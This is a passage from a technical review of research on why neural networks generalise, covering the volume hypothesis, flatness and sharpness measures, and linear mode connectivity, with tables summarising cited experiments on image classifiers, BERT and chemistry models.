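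Pakman and colleagues looked at the range between these studies. Drawing random networks until one fits the training data soon becomes impractical, because a network that picks among ten categories at random has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of getting 30 examples right. They instead used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The method takes a random walk through parameter space, changing a few weights at a time, and steers away from accuracy combinations it has visited often. They made this feasible by restricting every weight to +1 or −1. The longest run took 645 hours.

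The table shows results for their basic network on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The "typical random fit" is the test accuracy at which networks with perfect training accuracy are most common.

| Images | Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
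| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With ten categories, picking labels at random would give 10% accuracy. A typical random fit to 600 digits, found without gradient descent, gets 75% of new digits right, so the architecture and the data account for much, though not all, of why trained networks generalise.

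Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. The accuracy gap does shrink in percentage points, though not at every step, but some narrowing is to be expected as both methods improve because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The ratio of their error rates does not shrink consistently. On the digits, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose in the deeper and wider networks, but on the clothing images it fell in all three architectures. When gradient descent used small random batches, the ratio on the digits rose in two architectures and fell in one. The experiment therefore does not establish that random sampling would catch up with gradient descent given more data. Its networks also had only two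 possible values per weight, so they may differ from ordinary ones.

### When random sampling must fail

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. Their task is to recover a hidden low-rank matrix (a table of numbers) from weighted sums of its entries.

In a very small case, the matrix is two by two, and the training data give three of its entries, all equal to 1. Any value of the fourth entry fits the data. If the matrix has rank one, its second row is a multiple of its first, so the fourth entry must also be 1.

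If a model has a separate parameter for each entry, training on the three known entries leaves the fourth at its starting value. Alexander and colleagues instead studied networks that compute the matrix as a product of several weight matrices. The gradient for each weight matrix includes the others as factors, so tiny parts of the product grow slowly while the strongest part grows fastest. If the starting weights are small enough, one part fits the three known entries while the rest are still close to zero. The product then has nearly rank one, and its fourth entry is close to 1.

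Random sampling behaves differently:

- In a very wide network, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become nearly independent of one another. Finding networks whose first three entries are close to 1 then reveals nothing about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that, as the width grows, fitting the data becomes no more useful than drawing one network at random and ignoring the data.
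- In a very deep network, the product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all others, so it comes close to rank one by itself. For hidden matrices of rank one, they prove that the probability of a bad fit falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the depth.

In experiments with five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements, random sampling fell to chance level as width increased, but came close to gradient descent as depth increased to ten layers. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with one of the three activation functions.

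This proves that volume alone is sometimes not enough, but the proof has limits. The width result keeps the permitted training loss fixed as the network grows, so random sampling might still generalise if the limit on the loss were strict enough at each width. The result covers linear and tanh networks but not ReLU. The depth result requires linear networks, suitable measurements and a rescaling that keeps the size of the product constant. The width result does not contradict Madhow and Wang, because their bound requires more training examples as the network gets wider, while Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed.

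They also use a harder test than usual, measuring error only on inputs perpendicular to the span of the training inputs, where the fit determines nothing. An ordinary test set would include inputs partly or wholly in the span, and every exact fit gets the part within the span right.

### The volume around one trained network

Nobody could find weights that fit a language model's training data by guessing, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network. They estimate the volume of the region around it in which the network's output probabilities change by no more than a set limit. To do this, they measure how far the weights can move in random directions before exceeding the limit, and calculate the volume from these distances. The local learning coefficient describes only how fast such a volume shrinks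 as the limit is lowered.

The volume is hard to estimate because a few very long directions contribute almost all of it, and random directions usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose found that the plain estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close the result is to the true volume. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that randomly drawn starting weights would have about a 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of landing in the trained model's neighbourhood.

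They also repeated the poisoning experiment of Huang and colleagues with a newer image classifier. By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume than the ordinary network, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Its volume was larger for much of training, and fell below the ordinary network's at about the time it began to do much worse on held-out images. In most of these measurements, "the same behaviour" meant similar outputs on held-out images, so the volume is not a property of the training loss. But the difference in volume also appeared when they used only training images on which the two networks behaved alike.

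This only partly supports the hypothesis. The experiment compares the neighbourhoods of two networks, but the hypothesis is about the total volume of all good and all bad fits, which also depends on how many neighbourhoods of each kind there are. Training also has to reach the larger volume, and plain SGD did not reach it when Liu and colleagues started it from a bad solution.

Scherlis and Belrose themselves doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training produces each network with exactly the probability implied by its volume and loss. Gradient descent narrows the spread of the weights much faster in steep directions than in flat ones, so this version gives the wrong probabilities within a valley. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a particular valley is roughly proportional to the valley's volume, and they say that more research is needed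 to confirm or refute any specific version.

### Flat directions that hardly change the function

A different explanation is that most of the ways weights can vary within a preimage have little effect on the outputs people test. Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral. They computed the curvature of the training loss in every direction, then compared the classifier's decisions across the plane before and after moving the weights.

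- A step of length 10, half the length of the whole weight vector, in a random mixture of the 500 flattest directions left every label unchanged.
- A step of length 0.1 in the three steepest directions clearly moved the boundary between the classes.

Maddox and colleagues also prove a theorem about flat directions in linear models, but it covers only the training outputs. They found by experiment that test outputs also barely change along flat directions, and they illustrate this with a linear model built from sine waves.

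The experiment used random steps, which can miss a rare but important direction. If only one of the 500 directions changed some output, a random step would put about 1/500 of its squared length into that direction. Huang and colleagues deliberately searched for bad solutions and found them close to the path of ordinary training. The two results are compatible, because a random move through the flat directions usually changes little even if a deliberately chosen one can change a lot. Maddox and colleagues also compared labels, which can stay the same while the scores behind them change.

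Mao and colleagues found a similar regularity in whole training runs. They represented each network by the probabilities it gives to every category on a fixed set of images, and compared about 150,000 networks from different stages of training. This space has millions of dimensions, but a three-dimensional map captured 76% of the structure of the distances between networks. The choice of optimiser or penalty hardly affected the path a network took through the space during training. Networks with different architectures took distinguishable paths, and networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the path of the others.

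Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since successful runs tend to start near equal probabilities for all categories and move towards the same correct labels. The remaining 24% could also include disagreements between networks on individual images. Still, the finding fits the view that, for the usual kind of input, choices such as the optimiser matter less than the architecture and the data.

### Why the source of the new inputs matters

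Much of this evidence concerns new inputs that resemble the training data. For linear models, such inputs are easier because, with enough training data, they usually lie in the span of the training inputs. If a source can produce at most r linearly independent inputs and we draw D + 1 inputs from it, at most r of them can lie outside the span of all the others, because those that do are linearly independent of one another. Each input is equally likely to be the one left out of training, so the probability that the left-out input lies outside the span of the training inputs is at most r/(D + 1). With r = 100 and D = 9,999, this bound is 1%.

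For an overparameterised network, r can be larger than D, and the bound is then useless. A similar result could still hold approximately if most behavioural gradients lie close to a much smaller set of directions. The test outputs would then change only slightly as the weights move through the preimage, as Maddox and colleagues observed.

This argument does not apply to an input from a different source, because such an input was not equally likely to have been in the training set. The calculation behind the volume hypothesis has the same restriction. Training examples rule out networks that often err on inputs from the same source as those examples, but a network that errs only on other inputs remains however many examples there are.

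In the model wx + a·ReLU(x − b), for example, gradient descent without a penalty leaves the silent unit's output weight a at its starting value. Random sampling does not constrain a either, because among fits in which the unit is silent on the training data, a keeps its prior distribution.

A selection mechanism can still give the right answer when the fit leaves it open, as gradient descent did for the fourth entry of the matrix. Its answer was right because the hidden matrix had rank one. If the true fourth entry were 5, the three known entries would be the same, and training would still produce a value close to 1.

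## Does flatness predict generalisation in practice?

The model with a silent ReLU unit had two equally flat solutions whose outputs on the input 3 differed by 100, so flatness cannot determine how a network behaves on new inputs. Flatness might still correlate with that behaviour among the networks people actually train. To test this, researchers train many networks and compare each one's flatness with its test error.

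### How to measure flatness

The two most common measures of flatness are the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Other measures are based on how much the loss rises when the parameters are moved, either on average over random moves or for the worst move within a fixed distance.

Close to a minimum, the two approaches agree. Adding independent random noise with standard deviation ρ to every parameter raises the loss on average by about ρ²/2 times the trace. The worst parameter change of length ρ raises it by about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. The table compares two imaginary solutions with 1,000 parameters each, for ρ = 0.1.

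| Curvatures | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Average rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100, the rest 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 |

The first solution is flatter by the average measure and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure, so claims about "flat" solutions should include the measure used.

Rescaling a ReLU network can also make a solution look much sharper without changing its function. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, therefore used adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size. Take f(x) = a·ReLU(wx) again, trained on the input 1 with target 1. Raising w by 0.01 increases the squared error by 0.0001 if w and a are both 1, but by 1 if w is 0.01 and a is 100. Raising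 both weights by 10% increases the error by 0.044 in either case.

Even with this correction, sharpness depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its scores lowers the usual loss and the adaptive sharpness without changing which categories it picks. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing each network's scores by their standard deviation.

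### Why a flat solution might generalise

The informal argument is that training loss and test loss are averages over different examples from the same source, so their surfaces should be similar but slightly displaced. Suppose the test surface has the same shape as the training surface but is shifted by 0.1. The test loss at the training minimum is then 0.005 above its lowest value if the curvature is 1, and 0.5 above if the curvature is 100.

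This assumes that the training and test surfaces differ only by a small shift. In the model with the silent unit, adding the input 3 to the test data makes the test surface steep in a direction where the training surface is completely flat.

PAC-Bayesian bounds, a family of results from statistical learning theory, give a more precise argument. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, use them to derive several measures of sharpness. Choose a reference point θ₀ before seeing the training data, such as the starting weights, and add random noise of standard deviation σ to the trained weights θ. With high probability, the noisy network's average test error exceeds its average training error by at most roughly

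√( |θ − θ₀|² / (4σ²n) )

where n is the number of training examples. A flat solution tolerates more noise before its training error rises, so it allows a larger σ and a tighter bound. With 50,000 examples and weights that have moved a distance of 10, the bound is 0.22 for σ = 0.1. For σ = 0.01 it is 2.2, which is useless because an error rate can never exceed 1. Jiang and colleagues report that almost all existing bounds are useless in this way for current deep learning tasks.

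The bound also depends on how far the weights have moved from θ₀. The two solutions with the silent unit tolerate the same small noise, but the one with a = 100 lies much farther from zero. If θ₀ is zero, the bound is looser for that solution because of its large weight, not because of its curvature. The bound applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training data.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) proves a different link, based on the fact that scaling a weight has the same effect as scaling the feature it multiplies. For example, if a layer multiplies a feature value of 3 by a weight of 2, raising either number by 10% raises the product from 6 to 6.6. So if the loss barely changes when a layer's weights change proportionally, it also barely changes when the features entering that layer do. The network then gives similar outputs to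 new inputs whose features are close to those of a training example. These outputs are right if the new inputs also have the same correct label as that example.

Their measure, relative flatness, combines the curvature for one layer with the size of that layer's weights, and linear rescaling leaves it unchanged. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 it correlated with generalisation more strongly than earlier measures did. The theorem needs several assumptions:

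- The training examples come independently from the same distribution as the new inputs, and small clouds around their features approximate that distribution well.
- Labels are approximately constant within these clouds.
- Each input has one correct label, and inputs with the same features have the same label.
- The distribution of features is smooth, the network's functions are twice differentiable, and training has reached a local minimum.

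The first assumption fails for an input whose features are far from those of every training example. The second and third can fail even when the features are close to those of training examples. For example, the classifier that tells birds from cars by the background alone computes the same features for a bird in a street and a car in a street, although the correct labels differ. Even if the classifier is very flat and small changes to its features leave its answer unchanged, it labels both pictures "car".

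### Two thousand image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large comparison. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, because small differences in training loss can themselves predict test performance. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

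*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap, which is a network's test error minus its training error. For every pair of networks, it checked whether the network with the higher value of a measure also had the larger gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs where this is true minus the share where it is false. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal.

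A setting such as depth can create a correlation between sharpness and the gap by affecting both. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. They calculated that a measure that recorded depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362 over all pairs but only 0.11 by the within-group average.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
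|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scale-corrected | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness, original bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Average-case sharpness, scale-corrected | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| The true gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The best sharpness measure uses the largest proportional change to the weights that keeps the training error below 10% even in the worst direction. Its τ of 0.484 means it ordered about 74% of the pairs correctly. On the second test, it did slightly better than the true gap with some noise added. Sharpness-based measures performed best overall, which is evidence that flatness contains information about generalisation for this kind of network.

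The best measure worked better for some settings than for others. Its τ was 0.762 among networks that differed only in learning rate, but 0.148 among those that differed only in dropout. The original worst-case bound had a correlation of −0.359 across dropout values, so sharper networks usually had smaller generalisation gaps.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argued that averages like these can hide such failures. It tested whether each measure ranked networks correctly in every environment, meaning every combination of dataset and training settings it compared. It concluded that "no measure is robust", although some worked in most environments. For the house-number photographs alone, some measures were quite reliable in 90% of environments.

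Deliberately bad training data weakens the link further. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of networks, varying their size, data and the amount of noise in training. Some networks trained on wrong labels ended in very flat regions but generalised badly. In another comparison, two groups of networks had almost the same largest curvature but different test accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found a correlation between flatness and generalisation because they mostly examined reasonably good networks trained on reasonably good data. In their own experiments, test accuracy was highest when networks were in flat regions and low-loss paths also connected separately trained networks.

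The training data also affects how the loss behaves around a solution. In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) created sets of 512 points, half with each of two labels, and varied how thoroughly the labels were mixed among neighbouring points. With more mixing, the volume of low-loss parameters shrank faster near the trained network, but farther out the rate of change was nearly the same for all the datasets. Two networks trained on different data may therefore differ in flatness because of the data. A single number for flatness at the solution also does not show how the volume changes with distance.

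### Larger models and unfamiliar images

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the correlation holds for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and for networks trained on one large dataset and then adapted to another. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which should make it easier for any measure of sharpness to predict test error. They looked for a strong correlation between flatness and low test error, or at least for evidence that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too.

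They found neither. The first set was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from random starting weights, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Without correction for the scale of the scores, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error. With the correction, sharpness mainly separated networks trained with dropout and a related technique from those trained without them, and this division did not match the differences in test error.

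The second set consisted of CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images, and 71 versions of it that other researchers had trained further on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On three sets of unfamiliar images, including drawings and other artistic renditions, the flatter versions consistently did worse.

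The learning rate is a likely explanation. Higher learning rates tend to lead to flatter solutions, and when a network starts from random weights they can also improve generalisation, so flatness and low test error go together. But CLIP already has features that work well on unfamiliar images, and a high learning rate changes them more. The flatter versions of CLIP had moved farther from those features, which would explain their higher test error.

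For language, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had trained with different random seeds. These models performed almost equally well on familiar sentences, but their error rates on one group of HANS sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between sharpness and test error never exceeded 0.04 on the ordinary test or on any of the three HANS tests shown, so flatness did not help to tell the models apart.

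The researchers then checked whether their results differed from earlier ones because of the large datasets, the transformers or incomplete training. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. But across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, the correlation was weak or negative even among networks trained with the same augmentation, and networks with a tenfold difference in sharpness could have the same test error.

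*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also found that flatter versions of CLIP did worse on unfamiliar images. Sharpness measured separately for each layer followed the change in performance as the weights moved in a straight line from the original CLIP model to a further trained version, but overall sharpness did not. This result comes from networks between two related models, so it doesn't show that layer-by-layer sharpness would track performance in networks trained independently.

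### Why the flattest solution can fail

In a simple enough model, we can work out which measure of flatness should predict generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a linear model whose i-th coefficient βᵢ is the product of two trainable weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. When the data are simplified and sharpness is suitably corrected for scale, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of those values.

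Suppose one solution has the coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1, 1). The first is flatter on average (2 against 4), and the second is flatter in the worst case (1 against 2). The average-case measure favours the right kind of solution if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure does if all of them matter about equally. The better measure therefore depends on the true pattern, which cannot be determined from the measures. Even the right measure for the task had a correlation of only about 0.8 with test error across 200 trained models.

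In their 2023 work on sharpness minimisation, Wen and colleagues showed that a small change in architecture can have a similar effect. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and measured sharpness by the trace. Each input was a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two, which is XOR with extra irrelevant inputs.

| Architecture | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does training for flatness generalise? |
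|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases in the hidden layer | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

The results about the flattest solutions come from proofs, some of which require the training set to be large enough or suitably arranged, while the results about training come from experiments. Batch normalisation rescales each hidden unit using its values on the training set, and layer normalisation rescales all the hidden units together for each input.

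The network with biases shows how a solution can be as flat as possible and still have learned nothing general. Give every training example xᵢ a hidden unit of its own, with the value

ReLU(x·xᵢ − (d − 1))

For the input xᵢ, x·xᵢ is d, so the unit's value is 1. Every other input differs from xᵢ in the sign of at least one number, so x·xᵢ is at most d − 2 and the unit's value is 0. Each output weight can then equal the correct answer for one training example. This network fits the training data perfectly but returns 0 for every other input, where the correct answer is always 1 or −1.

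The memorising network can also be as flat as possible. If only one unit is active on a training example, with value h and output weight a, the squared length of the behavioural gradient on that example is h² + (d + 1)a², because the input numbers and the bias contribute d + 1 equal terms. An exact fit requires |a|·h = 1, so the squared length is at least 2√(d + 1), and rescaling the unit can reach that minimum. Activating more units on the example cannot lower it. When the loss is the average squared error, the trace is twice the average of these squared lengths, so the memorising network can reach the lowest possible trace, 4√(d + 1).

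A network that has learned the true rule can reach the same value. It needs four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is active only when both are 1. Each input activates exactly one unit, so the same calculation applies. The trace depends on how strongly the active units respond to each training example, but not on how many other inputs activate them.

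Without biases, no unit can respond to only one corner. Any nonzero set of weights gives a positive sum for at least a quarter of all possible inputs, so a unit that stores the answer for one input also affects the answers for many others. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest solutions without biases generalise once the number of training examples is somewhat larger than d.

The network with layer normalisation is harder to explain, because something other than flatness must have selected the solutions that generalise, and Wen and colleagues do not identify it.

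### Language models with the same training loss

A more favourable result comes from language models. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared how well models with nearly identical pre-training loss (the average error in predicting missing or next words) could be adapted to other tasks. Continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling improved results on those tasks. Models from standard training did better than models deliberately trained in an adversarial way to the same loss, and larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss.

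In the first two comparisons the models also have the same architecture, so differences in loss or size can't explain why one adapts better. The paper attributes this to the training algorithm favouring flatter solutions, and reports that flatness correlates with performance on the later tasks. It addresses the question about preimages more directly than most other studies because it compares networks with equal average loss.

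Models with equal average loss can still make different predictions on individual pieces of text, so these models need not share a preimage. Longer training could also make the models both better and flatter for separate reasons. The later tasks involve further training on labelled examples, so they test how useful a model's internal features are, not what the model would have done on an unfamiliar input without that training. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared BERT models after adapting them to the same task and tested them on unfamiliar sentences without further training, so their result doesn't contradict this one.

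### A claim to predict results on unfamiliar chemistry

Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Landscaper*, which presents software for analysing loss landscapes. They write that their measure identified a model's potential on out-of-distribution data "solely from ID [in-distribution] landscape geometry".

The measure, SMAD, describes a larger region than the Hessian does. The software moves the parameters along two to five of the directions in which the loss curves most, computes the loss at every point of a grid, and finds the separate dips in this sampled surface. A dip's depth is the height from its bottom to the lowest pass leading out. The software divides this depth by the full range of losses on the grid, then multiplies the result by the share of grid points in the dip. SMAD is the average of these values across the dips. For example, a dip of depth 2 that covers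 10% of a grid with a loss range of 10 has a value of 0.02. A low SMAD indicates a smoother surface.

Chen and colleagues ran the test on a chemical problem, predicting the selectivity of catalysts. They used six variants of one type of network, trained on results from published papers. Four variants differed in how many altered copies of the training data they used, and the other two had additional chemical features. The out-of-distribution data came from a separate set of experiments.

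| Variant | Error on published data | Error on new experiments | SMAD (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.80 | 0.57 | 6.8 |
| 10-fold augmentation | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| 20-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 22 |
| 100-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| Charge features | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Topological features | 0.65 | 0.55 | 4.7 |

SMAD had a rank correlation of 0.928 (p = 0.008) with error on the new experiments. But test error on published data, which can be calculated without analysing the loss landscape, had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the same errors.

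Chen and colleagues controlled for ordinary test error. They predicted each variant's error on the new experiments from a formula fitted to the other five. The typical mistake was 0.135 when the formula used only the error on published data, and 0.020 when it also used SMAD. The figures in the table show that most of this improvement comes from one variant. The variant without augmentation has an error of 0.80 on published data, while the others range from 0.64 to 0.67. A straight line fitted to those five predicts that its error on the new experiments will be 0.89, but the actual error was 0.57. This one prediction accounts for more than 90% of the squared error of the formula without SMAD. Guessing the average error of the other five variants each time gives a typical mistake of 0.041. The formula with SMAD still improves on that, but by a factor of two instead of almost seven.

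The new experiments were also not very different from the published ones. All six variants had lower error on them than on the published data, and the share of variation the networks explained fell by at most 0.10. Chen and colleagues caution that the sample is small. In another of their tests, on ten molecular properties, the trace of the Hessian correlated significantly with the difference in performance between two architectures, but SMAD did not.

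These results are consistent with the silent-unit counterexample, which rules out a general method for predicting outputs on new inputs from the local shape of the training loss. Flatness and error can still be correlated among six closely related networks, because a choice such as the amount of augmentation can affect both the landscape and the error. Chen and colleagues also computed the landscape from held-out published data, not the training data. SMAD follows the steepest directions, so it can miss the flat ones, along which outputs can change freely.

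*When Active Learning Fails* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from materials science in which results on familiar data were misleading. Two networks learned to predict how much energy it takes to form a material. One was trained without any materials containing fluorine, and the other without any containing iron. Their average errors on familiar materials were 0.036 and 0.037. On materials containing the missing element, the error was 0.064 for iron and 1.091 for fluorine, which is worse than always guessing the average.

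Dale and colleagues also plotted the loss around each trained network. With the training data, both plots had a clear minimum at the centre. With the fluorine materials, no minimum was visible in the plotted region. So around the same parameters, the loss can have a clear minimum on familiar data and no visible minimum on unfamiliar data. The two networks had different training sets and tests, so the plots don't compare two solutions with the same fit.

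### Predicting failures from internal representations

Other researchers look for signs of poor generalisation in a network's activations instead of its loss surface. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Each image produces a point in the space of that layer's activations, and the images in a category form a cloud of points. A final linear layer has to separate the clouds.

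They describe how easily it can do so by N, the smallest number of random dimensions in which the clouds can still be separated at least half the time. Their theory gives

N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of categories, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius and Ψ, between 0 and 1, is their "utility". These quantities give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the categories. Halving D halves N, so clouds of lower dimension are easier to separate.

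Chou and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on datasets such as CIFAR-10, using two optimisers and many settings. They then kept the features fixed and trained a new linear layer to recognise categories that were not in the original training data, such as those of CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the original categories could differ greatly on the new ones. Low values of D and Ψ on the original images were consistently associated with poor accuracy on the new categories, and these measures predicted that accuracy much better than accuracy on the original categories did. A low D helps separate the original categories, but Chou and colleagues suggest it can also mean the features have become too specialised for those categories.

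Chou and colleagues also tested 20 architectures for which a public software library provides two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer weights always have better ImageNet accuracy, but in architectures where the older weights had higher D and Ψ, the older weights worked better on new categories. This is a more demanding test than one family of six models, because the weights came from different training procedures and Chou and colleagues had already found the pattern in separate experiments.

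Measures of this kind can use information that the loss does not contain, because networks with identical outputs can have very different activations. But in the 2026 study of language-model checkpoints, measures of how widely activations spread did not consistently predict which checkpoints would generalise.

Chou and colleagues also address a different question from the one about preimages. They replace the network's final layer with a new one trained on labelled images of the new categories, so they predict how useful the features will be, not what the original network would output. The silent unit remains a counterexample for the original network's outputs, because its activations on the training data are the same whatever its output weight is.

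## Do separate basins correspond to different ways of generalising?

Flatness describes the loss landscape around a single solution. Arguments about training often consider the whole landscape and assume that each basin corresponds to one algorithm. On this view, training ends in one of these basins, perhaps the largest, and knowing which one would be enough to know how the network generalises. Testing this view requires a way to tell whether two trained networks lie in the same basin.

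### Averaging the weights of two networks

The usual test mixes the weights of two networks in varying proportions:

θ(α) = α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the second network to the first. The networks are linearly mode connected if the loss on this line never rises above the same mixture of the two end losses. If it does, there is a barrier between them.

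The small networks from earlier show how to read the result. All the pairs in this table have zero loss at both ends.

| Pair | Function at the midpoint | Loss at the midpoint | Same function at both ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR networks A and B | ReLU(p) − 0.5·ReLU(q − 0.5) | 0.27 | no |
| Network A and A with its two units swapped | 0 for every input | 0.25 | yes |
| Silent unit with a = 0 and a = 100 | x + 50·ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | no |

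Network A and its swapped copy compute the same function, but a barrier separates them because their incoming weights cancel when averaged. Researchers therefore try to line up the hidden units of two networks before they look for a barrier. This doesn't help for A and B, since pairing the units the other way gives the same loss of 0.27. The two solutions with the silent unit have no barrier between them, even though they compute different functions. Whether barriers go with different generalisation in real networks is an empirical question.

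### Two clusters of BERT models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found barriers between some pairs of the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had trained on MNLI from different random seeds. Earlier work on image classifiers had found no barriers between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

Juneja and colleagues compared pairs of models by their convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between the two models. Suppose the loss is 1 at both ends, 0.4 a quarter of the way along, 0.9 in the middle and 0.4 at three quarters. The loss never exceeds its value at the ends, but it rises by 0.5 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.5. They estimated the gap for every pair from the loss on 512 held-out MNLI examples, then used these gaps to group the models. Twelve models formed a separate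 cluster. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

| Test | Larger cluster | Cluster of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI examples | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS pairs where word overlap misleads | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |

None of the 12 models got more than about 16% of the HANS pairs right, whereas guessing would give 50%, so neither cluster had learned to avoid the word-overlap shortcut. Models in the larger cluster also tended to use a second shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied any complete phrase or clause inside it. ("If the doctor left, the lawyer stayed" does not imply "the doctor left".) Models that avoided this error tended to be in the smaller cluster, but Juneja and colleagues suspect that they avoided it only because they did not use sentence structure at all. The larger cluster therefore seems to rely on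 a shortcut based on syntax, and the smaller cluster on one based on unordered words.

The clusters also differ in MNLI accuracy, so they could simply separate better models from worse ones. HANS accuracy separates them somewhat more cleanly, which counts against this explanation. A model's cluster also predicted its HANS accuracy much better than its sharpness did. The best match found between the models' units left them in place, so swapped units probably don't explain the barriers. Gaps recomputed from the training loss alone were still strongly related to HANS accuracy, so for these models the large-scale shape of the training loss did carry information about how they would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

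The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Juneja and colleagues trained 100 BERT models to recognise duplicate questions and again found two clusters. On questions with rearranged words, the clusters' average scores were 0.436 and 0.424 out of 1. Scores on ordinary questions separated the clusters more cleanly, so a difference in general quality could explain the result. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, barriers separated one of 48 models from all the others. That model did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but one model is weak evidence.

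The clusters also depend on the training procedure. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters. BERT also showed no clear clusters when the researchers trained the final classifier first and the rest of the network afterwards.

Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between models from the two clusters, along which the loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant. If a basin is any connected region of low loss, both clusters lie in the same basin. They are separate in that the straight line between them leaves this basin. Models partway along the curved path did worse on HANS than the better of the two endpoints, so the low-loss region between the clusters contains many models that rely on word overlap.

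### Networks that follow a planted cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, deliberately created the difference between networks. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 photograph, whose position depended on the photograph's category, and trained one ResNet-18 on these images and another on images without boxes. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. Moving the box to a random position sharply lowered the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

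The straight line between them had a barrier, even after the researchers lined up the hidden units. A simple curve did not:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ₁₂ + t²·θ₂

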